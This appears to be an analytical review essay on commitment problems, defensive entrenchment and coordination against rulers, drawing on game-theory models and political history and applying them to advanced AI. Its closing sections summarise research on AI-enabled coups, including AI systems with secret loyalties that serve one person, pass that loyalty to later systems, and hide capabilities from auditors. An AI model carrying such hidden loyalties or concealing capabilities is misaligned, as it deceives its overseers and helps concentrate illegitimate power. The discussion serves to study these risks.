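A cost that the leader pays whether or not it keeps its promise does not change its choice. This applies to sunk costs, which it pays at once, and to instalment costs, which it pays later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. In other settings, such costs can still show that a state means what it says, because only a sincere state will bear them. Patell and Guest prove that they cannot show this here. If a preventive war would cost the leader 20, a leader with no wish to dominate would pay up to 20 to prevent it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because peace would also preserve its chance of dominance. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any cost that a restrained one would.

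Tying hands means arranging to be penalized for a later breach, for instance by making a public promise that voters and foreign governments will remember. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, even an aggressive leader holds back, and its rivals needn't know which kind of leader they face. But it isn't clear who would impose such a penalty. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Foreign governments normally punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a leader might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

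Even a penalty large enough to deter today's leaders might not deter their successors. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units from war and 200 from being trampled. The rival then does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a restrained government will turn into one the penalty wouldn't deter.

Patell and Guest also suggest measures that the United States could begin soon, including conducting regular diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and appointing officials with a record of caution. Congress could demand a greater say over first strikes, but the details of the law would matter. For example, a bill proposed in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons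 might meet neither condition. Some measures could also backfire by suggesting that the government knew new weapons were coming. Patell and Guest expect each measure to be weak by itself but think several together might reassure a worried rival.

### Giving up the option

A promise would be much more convincing if the leader couldn't break it. Patell and Guest call such an arrangement a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the leader might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other states, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when their own government orders it.

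Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. An AI that never designed a weapon could still make scientific discoveries that its owners turned into weapons, so a complete guarantee might have to forbid much useful research. And because AI systems help build their successors, each generation would have to refuse to build another without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that a technique for fixing the behaviour of AI systems indefinitely could also fix malicious or badly chosen principles. Such a technique would resemble MacAskill's scheme for an AGI that enforces a constitution through all later generations. A leader that could make its promise unbreakable this way would therefore also have a tool for lock-in.

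The leader could instead build guarantees into its weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, and their sensors would have to be impossible for either the leader or its enemies to fool. A missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it only needs to detect its own location.

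Escrow takes a different approach. The leader hands something valuable to a third party and loses it if it breaks its promise. Unlike reputation, this creates a material penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish the leader afterwards. Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for it and then attack. One answer is to keep many of the leader's AI chips permanently in a country it doesn't control, while letting it use them remotely.
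- The deposit has to be worth at least as much as dominance, and it may lose its importance as the leader grows richer. It could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.
- The leader might use its new power to take the deposit back. The holder could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, which would force the leader to strike its victim and the holder at the same time.

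A related proposal would automatically cut the power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detected a first strike by its forces. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for an automatic penalty, since United Nations sanctions were to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. However, a false alarm would do far more damage under this proposal.

Sunk and instalment costs do nothing to restrain a state with a decisive advantage, and fear of a bad reputation probably does little. Escrow could work if the holder can destroy the deposit in time and the leader cannot easily replace it. A foreclosure guarantee could restrain even a leader that does not fear punishment, but it is the least feasible option. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of the stronger measures today.

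### How doubt can help

These results assume that the leader is certain to get a decisive advantage. Real adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. They only need enough reassurance to prefer waiting to war.

Suppose again that a rival will attack if it thinks its chance of being trampled is above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival, for a combined risk of 15%. To prevent the attack, reassurance only has to lower the last figure from 60% to 40%. If the rival were sure that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, reassurance would have to lower that figure to 10%. Rivals are also more willing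 to tolerate an advantage they expect to be temporary, because the leader only has to keep its promise until they catch up.

Powell describes a case in which better information about an opponent made war more likely. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure how far his ambitions went. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they faced an opponent whose demands they were unwilling to meet.

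Uncertainty about who will win can also be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives is the main source of danger, because states may misread each other's progress and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Whether uncertainty helps depends on whether it makes a rival think the danger is smaller or greater. A leader that reassures rivals because nobody knows whether it can win will reassure them less as evidence of its lead grows.

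### Could anyone win decisively?

In his essay for the same collection, Fearon doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state. He argues that the leading power would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that remained. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The rival could add decoys or move its forces at random. If missile defences became excellent, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leading power's cities. A richer economy and a better army wouldn't solve this problem, as America's inability to coerce North Korea suggests.

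If he is right, there is much less reason to move first. In Fearon's earlier model, a state whose chances in war don't fall never attacks, however low the cost of war. A small fall can still cause an attack if the cost is low. With δ at 0.95 and *c* at 0.1, a fall from 50% to 46% is enough. The same fall would not cause an attack if *c* were above about 0.26, and a war between nuclear powers would surely cost more than that. The leader's promise also becomes easier to believe, because the leader has less to gain by breaking it.

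Fearon's argument is strongest when applied to one nuclear power conquering another. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Mutual vulnerability would not directly protect states without nuclear weapons or stop a government from entrenching itself at home. Fearon's own example, North Korea, shows how nuclear weapons can protect such a regime from outsiders who want to remove it.

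Karl Mueller, in another of the essays, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. The chances and costs in the formula are then decision-makers' own estimates. A government that wrongly expects its chances to fall to 5% has the same motive to attack as one that is correct. Conversely, rivals who wrongly believe that nuclear weapons will always protect them may do nothing while someone gains a decisive lead.

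Such beliefs may be hard to change. Mueller notes that foreign audiences tend to pick out the words and actions that fit their existing suspicions. A leading power might reassure rivals by leaving its AI facilities open to attack, but only if the rivals believed they could do enough damage to deter misconduct. This would make the facilities harder to protect. Rivals may also suspect governments of controlling what companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on the game of Go as an extension of American state power. However, Mueller warns against assuming that China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let Americans build AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use.

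*Against racing to AGI* questions how much a country would gain by winning the race. A decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps, and the next AI model might give its owner only a small edge over rivals with the previous one. Diminishing returns could make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Competitors might also train their own systems on a leader's outputs or steal its models. The paper puts AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, and only the highest level would protect them against the best-equipped states. A huge and sudden lead would also carry the risk of losing control that Katzke and Futerman describe.

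The paper therefore lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the same table a country gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is still better if the country has even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back. If the payoff from racing alone fell to 2, restraint would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back. The numbers are only illustrative, but for a cautious country with any doubt about its rival to choose restraint, racing alone has to be clearly worse than mutual restraint.

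A smaller prize would also make the leader's promises more credible, since a smaller penalty would outweigh the gain from breaking them. A rival that expected to catch up by copying would also have less reason to attack. But the paper includes sabotage and military strikes among the things that might stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage. To the extent that such attacks are what stop it, doubting that a leader will gain a decisive advantage is no reason to expect peace.

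## Entrenchment in self-defence: the theory and the political record

A state that doesn't believe its rival's promises may attack while it still can. It may also use its current power to make its position hard for the rival to undo later. Even people who want only safety may resort to this defensive entrenchment. Nobody has yet tried to lock in a regime with AI, but political parties have protected themselves this way for centuries.

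### From navies to institutions

The theory began with arms races. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) used the term "security dilemma" for the problem that a state which makes itself safer often makes other states less safe, whether or not it means to. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy large enough to do that could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade.

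How badly a state behaves in this situation depends mainly on what it would suffer if others took advantage of it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. Fear can also narrow the options people consider. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 that favoured building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but did not mention the option of neither building.

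The security dilemma is also milder if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and if defending is easier than attacking. Political institutions differ in similar ways. An independent court or a secret ballot can protect every party at once, but a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour makes itself safer only by making its opponents less safe.

An advantage for the defence normally helps to keep the peace, but Jervis notes that it can also help an attacker keep what he has seized if he can fortify it quickly, as it helped the German army in France during the First World War. Entrenchment often favours whoever goes first in the same way. A bare majority may be enough to change the rules, while changing them back takes a much larger one, and AI-enforced institutions would be an extreme case of this.

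### When self-protection pays

Suppose a party in power has a probability *p* of keeping it. If it loses, its rival will undo a policy worth *x* to it. The party can prevent this by entrenching the policy, at a cost of *k* in lost flexibility, because it will then find the policy hard to change as well. It does better to entrench when

(1 − *p*)*x* > *k*.

If *x* is 10 and *k* is 3, the party entrenches when its chance of keeping power is below 70%, even if it is neither greedy nor hostile.

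The political scientist Terry Moe used this kind of reasoning to explain why many American public agencies look badly designed. A group that holds power only briefly writes rigid rules for its agency, limits later oversight and gives the courts a larger role, so that opponents can't easily turn the agency against its purpose. These restrictions also bind the group that created the agency. They last because several separate bodies must agree to repeal an American law, whereas in a parliamentary system the next majority can repeal it alone.

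Moe paid little attention to how much parties' prospects differ. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) addresses that gap. When one party is very likely to win, only the weaker one protects its policies from interference. In the example above, a party with an 80% chance of winning expects to lose 2 if it leaves its policy unprotected, which is less than the 3 it would give up to protect it. Its rival, if it gets into office, has a 20% chance of staying there and expects to lose 8 without protection. By the same logic, a government or company with a lead in AI has more reason to entrench if it expects to fall behind than if it expects to stay ahead.

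De Figueiredo also finds that uncertainty about elections can help parties cooperate. Suppose a party in office gains 4 by scrapping its rival's programmes, and loses 10 whenever the rival scraps its own. Without a truce, a party that wins half of all elections loses an average of 3 per term, so it would benefit from one. A party that wins 80% of them gains an average of 1.2 and is better off without a truce. Close competition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. More even odds make it more likely that either both parties protect their policies or neither does.

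This assumes that the loser of one election can win another. If the rival would use its victory to entrench itself for good, the loss is far larger. With *x* at 100 and *k* still at 3, a party entrenches unless it is at least 97% sure of keeping power. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each party more reason to fear the other.

### Courts as insurance

One way to weaken this motive is to reduce what the loser stands to lose. Jervis discusses a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they emigrated. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to be among the first to leave.

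Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) explains constitutional courts in a similar way. Politicians who write a constitution often give judges the power to strike down laws, including laws the politicians may later want to pass. Ginsburg argues that they do this as insurance, so that they can challenge the new government in court if they end up in opposition. Drafters who expect to keep winning have less need of it. In South Korea in 1987, where no camp could be sure of power, the drafters created a strong court that citizens could petition directly. In Taiwan, where one party dominated for decades, the court was weaker. If such a court cuts *x* from 10 to 4 in the small model, a party entrenches only when its chance of keeping power is below 25%.

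Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the theory on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014). Countries were more likely to adopt constitutional review when the gap in seats between the two largest parties was small. The spread of international norms and the needs of federal systems explained little.

However, creating a court is easier than respecting its independence. Maria Popova (2010) found that judges were less independent in Ukraine than in Russia, although Ukrainian politics was more competitive. Ukrainian incumbents who might soon lose office wanted favourable rulings immediately. Aylin Aydın (2013) found that political competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. Protecting a court's independence is useful insurance against losing office only if the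 next government is likely to respect that independence too.

A court can also be a means of entrenchment. In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), Ran Hirschl argues that elites who are losing their majority transfer power to judges who share their outlook. Giving judges more power might therefore protect everyone or mainly the elites who gave it to them, depending on who chooses the judges and whether the court defends the right to compete for power or a particular set of policies.

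### Democracies that exclude their enemies

Some constitutions restrict opponents directly. Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had fled Nazi Germany, coined the term "militant democracy" in 1937. He argued that fascists used free speech, free assembly and elections to destroy the system that granted them, and that democracies should respond with measures such as banning subversive parties and private militias. He accepted that this might mean suspending basic rights for a time, and was willing to call the result "authoritarian" democracy.

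West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 adopted part of this programme. It allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order, and under Article 79(3) no majority, however large, can pass an amendment that would affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy or the division of the country into states. But these principles leave most policies open, and they protect the rights of whoever is in opposition, including the opponents of the people who wrote them.

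The ban on parties is harder to keep neutral, because somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy of democracy. German courts have used the power sparingly, banning a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the far-right National Democratic Party had unconstitutional aims, but refused to ban it because it had no realistic prospect of achieving them. This test limits abuse, but it also means the court must wait until a party is strong enough to be dangerous, when a ban would exclude many more voters.

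Germany entrenched more of its system in December 2024, when parliament wrote the main rules of the Constitutional Court, including the judges' twelve-year terms, into the Basic Law. An ordinary majority can no longer change them. Supporters cited Poland and Hungary, where governments had brought constitutional courts under their influence. The Alternative for Germany, the party many supporters wanted to guard against, voted against the change. Its voters could see the measure as the older parties protecting a court whose judges those parties had chosen.

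### The American redistricting contest

The fight over American congressional districts shows what happens when two evenly matched parties each fear the other. States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. Whoever draws the lines can gerrymander, or arrange them so that one party wins more seats with the same votes. In July 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their map early. His party held a slim majority in the House of Representatives and faced midterm elections, in which the president's party usually loses seats. According to Ballotpedia, Texas enacted a map on 29 August that shifted five Democratic districts towards the Republicans.

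California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promised to "fight fire with fire". Because an independent commission drew California's districts, the Democratic legislature needed voters' permission to replace the map. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 50* (2025) describes the changes as temporary and as a response to Texas. The new map applies through the 2030 election, and the commission resumes its work in 2031. More than 60% of voters approved the change, according to the California Senate elections committee. Republicans pointed to states such as Illinois, where Democrats had already drawn maps in their own favour, so each party could present its own map as a defence.

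More states followed, several after the Supreme Court weakened federal protection for districts with large minority populations in April 2026. By September, nine states had new maps, according to ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026). Seven favoured Republicans. The other two, California's and one that resulted from a court ruling in Utah, could help Democrats. If every map had worked as designed, Republicans would have gained up to nine seats overall.

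Republicans lost heavily instead. *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reports that in Texas they won only one of their five target seats and lost two they already held. All five Republicans whom California had targeted lost. *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (Associated Press, 2026) partly explains why. Under the new lines, Trump would have won over 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts his party had redrawn, but many voters had since turned against him. The new lines also hurt some incumbents. One Texas Republican lost in a district where about three in five voting-age residents were new to her.

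It is less clear that the maps backfired. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that Republicans won several more seats than they probably would have in the same election under the 2024 maps. North Carolina's map may have hurt them, but those in Texas and Florida helped. This is the better comparison for judging whether redistricting worked as insurance. The new maps saved Republicans some seats, but far too few to offset their losses, and Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats.

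The redistricting contest has slowed since the election but has not ended. ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that, as of early December, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic Speaker, wants Congress to ban both partisan and mid-decade gerrymandering but says his party won't "unilaterally disarm". The Democratic governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania have no plans to redraw, but Wisconsin's incoming Democratic governor would sign a new map, and Maryland voters have made redrawing legally easier. Among Republicans, Indiana's governor has dismissed the idea of trying again, according to National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026). Mississippi is one of four states that may redraw before 2028, according to Stanton's *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After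 Midterm Blue Tsunami* (2026).

A federal ban would let each party stop without trusting the other, because courts could enforce it. It would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Countries competing over AI have no such authority above them, so their problem is harder than the American parties' problem.

### How short protection becomes long

New maps gave Republicans limited protection because voters could still remove them. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how leaders could use one period of secure power to obtain a longer one. The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the leaders would have ruled for 310 years after five periods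 and for more than 10,000 after ten.

This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If that risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the leaders have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10%, their chance of staying in power for ten periods is 35%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero over later periods. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. It could also come through measures with a good purpose. For example, widespread surveillance might help a government stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and would also help it stay in office.

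Leaders also don't need unusual ambition to keep extending their rule. Whatever they value, power helps them protect it, and giving it up can look reckless to anyone who fears a later fascist takeover. MacAskill adds that a fascist could have the same worry about communism or liberal democracy. Because every side can use the argument, it gives no reason to favour one side's entrenchment over another's, and if all sides accept it, they face the security dilemma again.

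The argument also leaves out much of the harm of permanent entrenchment, which preserves people's mistakes along with their values. The United States Constitution, which MacAskill offers as a possible example of liberal values that might last for a very long time, also spent its first twenty years preventing Congress from banning the import of slaves. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its plan contains an error as bad as the rival's victory, then *k* is 30 when *x* is 100, and the threshold for entrenching falls from 97% back to 70%. This value of keeping options open won't persuade someone who is certain of being right, because that person sets *k* close to zero.

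### When expiry dates hold

A government that fears a rival might lose less from temporary protection than from permanent entrenchment if it expects the threat to pass. Suppose it has a 60% chance of keeping power, with *x* at 100 and *k* at 30. Its expected loss is 40 if it does nothing and 30 if it entrenches itself permanently. Temporary protection that covers the most dangerous years might impose a loss of 5 and remove three quarters of the risk, for a total expected loss of 15. But if the danger will last and temporary protection removes only a quarter of the risk, the total is 35 and the government prefers permanent entrenchment.

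An expiry date also has to stay in place until it arrives. The slave-trade clause expired on time. The Constitution barred any amendment to it before 1808, but Congress banned the trade from the first day it was allowed to. The states that wanted the protection could not extend it by themselves. The same was true in South Africa, where the interim constitution of 1993 guaranteed the larger minority parties a place in the cabinet for five years. The outgoing National Party had wanted power-sharing to last longer, but after the 1994 election it no longer had the votes to insist on it.

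A party may also want its own measures to expire in case it loses office. In 1798 the American Federalists made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and set the law to expire on the last day of President John Adams's term. If it had lasted longer, an opponent who defeated Adams could have used it against the Federalists. Adams lost the next election, and the law expired on schedule.

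The German Enabling Act of March 1933, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, was also temporary and was due to end in 1937. By then the Nazis had used it to abolish every other party, removing the people who might have insisted that it end. A parliament of Nazi supporters renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

People sometimes keep a temporary arrangement because they like it. West Germany's founders meant the Basic Law to serve until the country reunited and could adopt a new constitution, but in 1990 the eastern states joined the Federal Republic under the Basic Law instead.

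California's map will be a further test. Prolonging it would take another constitutional amendment, which voters would have to approve, but they approved the first exception by a wide margin. The columnist Dan Walters expects pressure to keep partisan maps (*California's Gerrymander Worked*, CalMatters, 2026). The five new Democratic members will want to stay in Congress, and California will probably lose three to five seats after the 2030 census because of slow population growth. Texas's map, and what other Republican states do before then, may also affect how safe Californians feel giving up their own.

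An expiry clause in an AI treaty, like the one in the Enabling Act, would work only if others could make the party holding the powers give them up. They may have no means of doing so if that party also controls the AI systems that enforce the law.

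## Models of how subjects and officials coordinate against a ruler

Within a country, the people who might make a ruler give up power are the ruler's subjects, the soldiers and officials who carry out orders, and the allies who share power at the top. Economists and political scientists have modelled why each group may hesitate to act. They did so mostly without AI in mind, but it is fairly easy to see where AI would change their results.

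### Why a hated regime can look secure

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains it as a trade-off in which people gain from being known to support the stronger side but suffer from pretending to believe what they don't. They don't weigh how much they would like a new regime, because one person's public stance has almost no effect on whether the old one survives.

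Let *S* be the share of the population that openly opposes the regime. Suppose a reputation as a loyal subject is worth 10(1 − *S*), a reputation as an opponent is worth 10*S*, and a woman who privately hates the regime loses 6 by hiding it. She speaks out when 10*S* is at least 10(1 − *S*) − 6, so her threshold is *S* = 20%. If that loss rises to 8, her threshold falls to 10%.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, uses a society of ten people to show how a small change in one person's threshold can set off a revolt. Their thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests alone, so the opposition is 10% of the population, which is too small for anyone else to join. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, which brings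 the opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine people are in revolt and only the tenth still supports the government.

Other small differences matter just as much:

| Thresholds (%) | People in open opposition |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |
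| 0, and 20 for each of the other nine | 1 |

In the third row, the third person will join only once 30% of the population is protesting, rather than 20%, so the revolt stops at two people. In the last row, people are much readier to revolt, with an average threshold of only 18% compared with 46% in the second row, but nobody will join the first protester.

An observer can see how many people protest but not their thresholds, so the societies in the first and last rows look identical and stable. Even the people in them don't know how close they are to a revolt, because each knows only their own threshold. Kuran recounts that in September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, was privately doubtful in the spring of 1978. Such revolutions seem inevitable afterwards, because people reveal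 grievances they had hidden, and historians can use these to explain what happened. The new rulers then turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution, which is another form of defensive entrenchment. Kuran suggests that a major reason is that they remember how quickly their predecessors' support vanished.

The first society also has a second equilibrium. If nine people revolted at once, the opposition would be 90%, which is above each of their thresholds, so none of them would want to stop. The regime was therefore vulnerable even before the second person's bad day at the ministry, and, as in a stag hunt, its opponents lacked only a way to coordinate.

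*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) studies an earlier version of this kind of model, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, and finds that one person can set off a sudden cascade through much of a population, although the probability may be extremely small. Suppose each person has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before they will, and every threshold from zero to the entire rest of the population is equally likely. The chance that everyone ends up protesting is about 24% with ten people and 2.7% with a hundred, because one gap in the sequence of thresholds is enough to stop the revolt. Wide gaps are likely in a divided society. In an example from *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026), the cascade spreads to the five people with low thresholds but never reaches the five with high ones.

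People may also join protests because of what they learn from them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann in which citizens judge the opposition's strength by the turnout. Even a small protest can grow explosively if it is larger than people expected. This growth depends on people believing the numbers they see, unlike Kuran's bandwagon, which people join because there is safety in numbers.

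### Wronging one group at a time

Kuran's model gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Rulers can exploit such differences by treating groups unequally, which Weingast (1997) examines in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*.

In Weingast's game, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B. For illustration, suppose each group starts with 8 and the ruler takes 6 from B. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and B gets its property back. If only one resists, the ruler stays in power and keeps what he took.

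| | A gives in | A resists |
|---|---|---|
| **B gives in** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 7, B gets 2 |
| **B resists** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Group A does better by giving in, whatever group B does. Group B can see this and gives in too, although the two groups together could have removed the ruler.

A might still help if it expects to need B's help later. Suppose the groups agree to defend each other, and that if either fails to do so, neither ever helps the other again. The ruler can then take 6 from each in every later round. Resisting brings A 7 now and 8 in each later round, while giving in brings 8 now and 2 in each later round. A therefore resists if it gives the future a weight δ of at least one seventh, a low threshold. But the ruler can also offer A a share of what he takes from B. If A expects to receive 10 in every round, it has no reason to help B, however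 much it cares about the future. An alliance between the ruler and one group can therefore be as stable as mutual defence.

The groups also have to agree on which acts by the ruler count as violations. If group A thinks the ruler has only taxed group B, A will not see this as an attack on their pact. Weingast argues that a constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts both groups will resist, as Whigs and Tories did in England after 1688. These limits have to be self-enforcing, meaning that rulers obey them because they would otherwise lose power.

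Officials face a similar problem when a ruler orders them to carry out an abuse. A whole ministry can stop the policy by refusing, but an official who refuses alone may lose his job. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights law can coordinate what officials expect of one another. For this to work, the law has to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows roughly what it requires, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Campaigns to publicise the law are therefore useful even when no court will enforce it.

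Whether officials help a ruler also depends on who they expect to govern next. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law*, point out that a law-abiding government won't enforce the unlawful acts of its predecessor. Suppose an official will help a ruler only for an expected reward of at least 8, and the ruler offers him a confiscated house worth 10. If the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a lawful government will soon return and take the house back, the offer is worth only 7 to him, and he refuses. Each refusal makes the ruler's fall more likely, which lowers the value of the houses offered to other officials.

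### Allies who may be next

Rulers usually share power with a few people, such as generals or party leaders, who could remove them by acting together. Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) examines how rulers escape these allies' control. In the paper's model, the ruler takes power from them in small steps, and they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. For example, they may not be able to tell whether the appointment of a new security adviser is routine or the start of a power grab.

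Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 while power remains shared, 2 under a ruler who answers to nobody, and 0 after a failed rebellion. A successful rebellion restores power-sharing. If *s* is the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *g* the chance that the ruler is grabbing power, rebelling is worth 10*s* and waiting is worth 10 − 8*g*. At first *s* is 60%, so the allies rebel only if *g* is above 50%. The ruler's first step makes them 40% sure of a power grab, so they wait. But the step also reduces *s* to 40%, and they now have to be more than 75% sure to rebel. A second step makes them 70% sure and reduces *s* to 20%. By the time they are certain, rebelling is worth no more than waiting. Svolik calls rulers "contested" while their allies can still remove them and "established" once the allies no longer can.

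*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) explains why allies often don't help a ruler get rid of one of their number. In its model, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, and nobody can make a binding promise about what will happen afterwards. Take three generals with power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then outweigh the weaker and expel him as well. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three are safe even if they dislike each other and don't believe in the rule of law.

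This protection depends on the exact balance of power. If a fourth general has power of 10, the first three have 12 between them and can expel him, knowing that they will be safe with one another afterwards. If he has 13, he can expel them all. Larger groups are not always safer. A group of four generals of nearly equal strength is less stable than a group of three, because any three of them can expel the fourth and then be safe with one another.

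A ruler may accept some of these limits willingly because of the commitment problem. People who help someone to power want a reward, and a ruler whom nobody can punish will be tempted to withhold it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, finds that a would-be ruler can recruit more support by organising supporters into a court that could depose the ruler.

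### When the ruler no longer needs people

In all these models the ruler depends on people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. They are concerned about systems that outperform top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. That expectation restrains people who might otherwise join a plot, but it would not restrain machines built to obey one person.

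In Weingast's game, AI soldiers reduce the chance that joint resistance succeeds. If a failed revolt lowers B's payoff by only 1, joining A in revolt is worthwhile for B when the chance of success is above one in six. If punishment would leave B with a payoff of −8, the chance must be above two in three. With AI soldiers, the ruler also has less need to buy A's support, so A can't count on its share of the property taken from B. A therefore has a stronger reason to help B early on, but can do little later.

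A ruler may be able to prevent a revolt by replacing only a few people. In the second row of Kuran's society, where the revolt reached nine people, suppose the ten are officials and the ruler replaces the second with a loyal AI system. The first official then refuses orders alone, because the third won't refuse until 20% of the officials have. The ruler would have to know whom to replace, and preference falsification normally hides this from rulers too. The uncertainty that keeps people from revolting therefore also protects them. AI that could infer private opinions from people's messages and movements would remove this protection without helping opponents learn about one another.

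AI surveillance could also remove the protection that protesters get from being in a large crowd. If the police can arrest 100 people a night, a protester faces a 50% chance of arrest in a crowd of 200 and 1% in a crowd of 10,000. A system that identified everyone and punished them later would make the risk the same in both crowds. Suppose it imposes an extra penalty of 4 on every open opponent, however many there are. With the payoffs used above, every threshold in the second row rises by 20 points, and nobody is willing to protest first. Even if nine people revolted together, the most cautious would drop out, then the next most cautious, until nobody was left.

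Svolik's allies would have a different difficulty, because a power grab might involve no steps they can see. Davidson and colleagues discuss AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but actually serve one person. The leader of an AI project might have such a loyalty built into one generation of systems, which would then pass it to the systems they help build, including some used by the armed forces. The leader might also keep the most capable systems for private use and understate what they can do. In the example above, the allies' estimate *g* would then stay near zero while *s* fell, and they would never see a reason to rebel. Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalties would have been hard to hide in the AI of early 2025, but they expect both hiding and detecting them to become easier as AI improves. It is unclear whether hiding or detection will improve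 faster, and auditors may have weaker AI than the project they are auditing.

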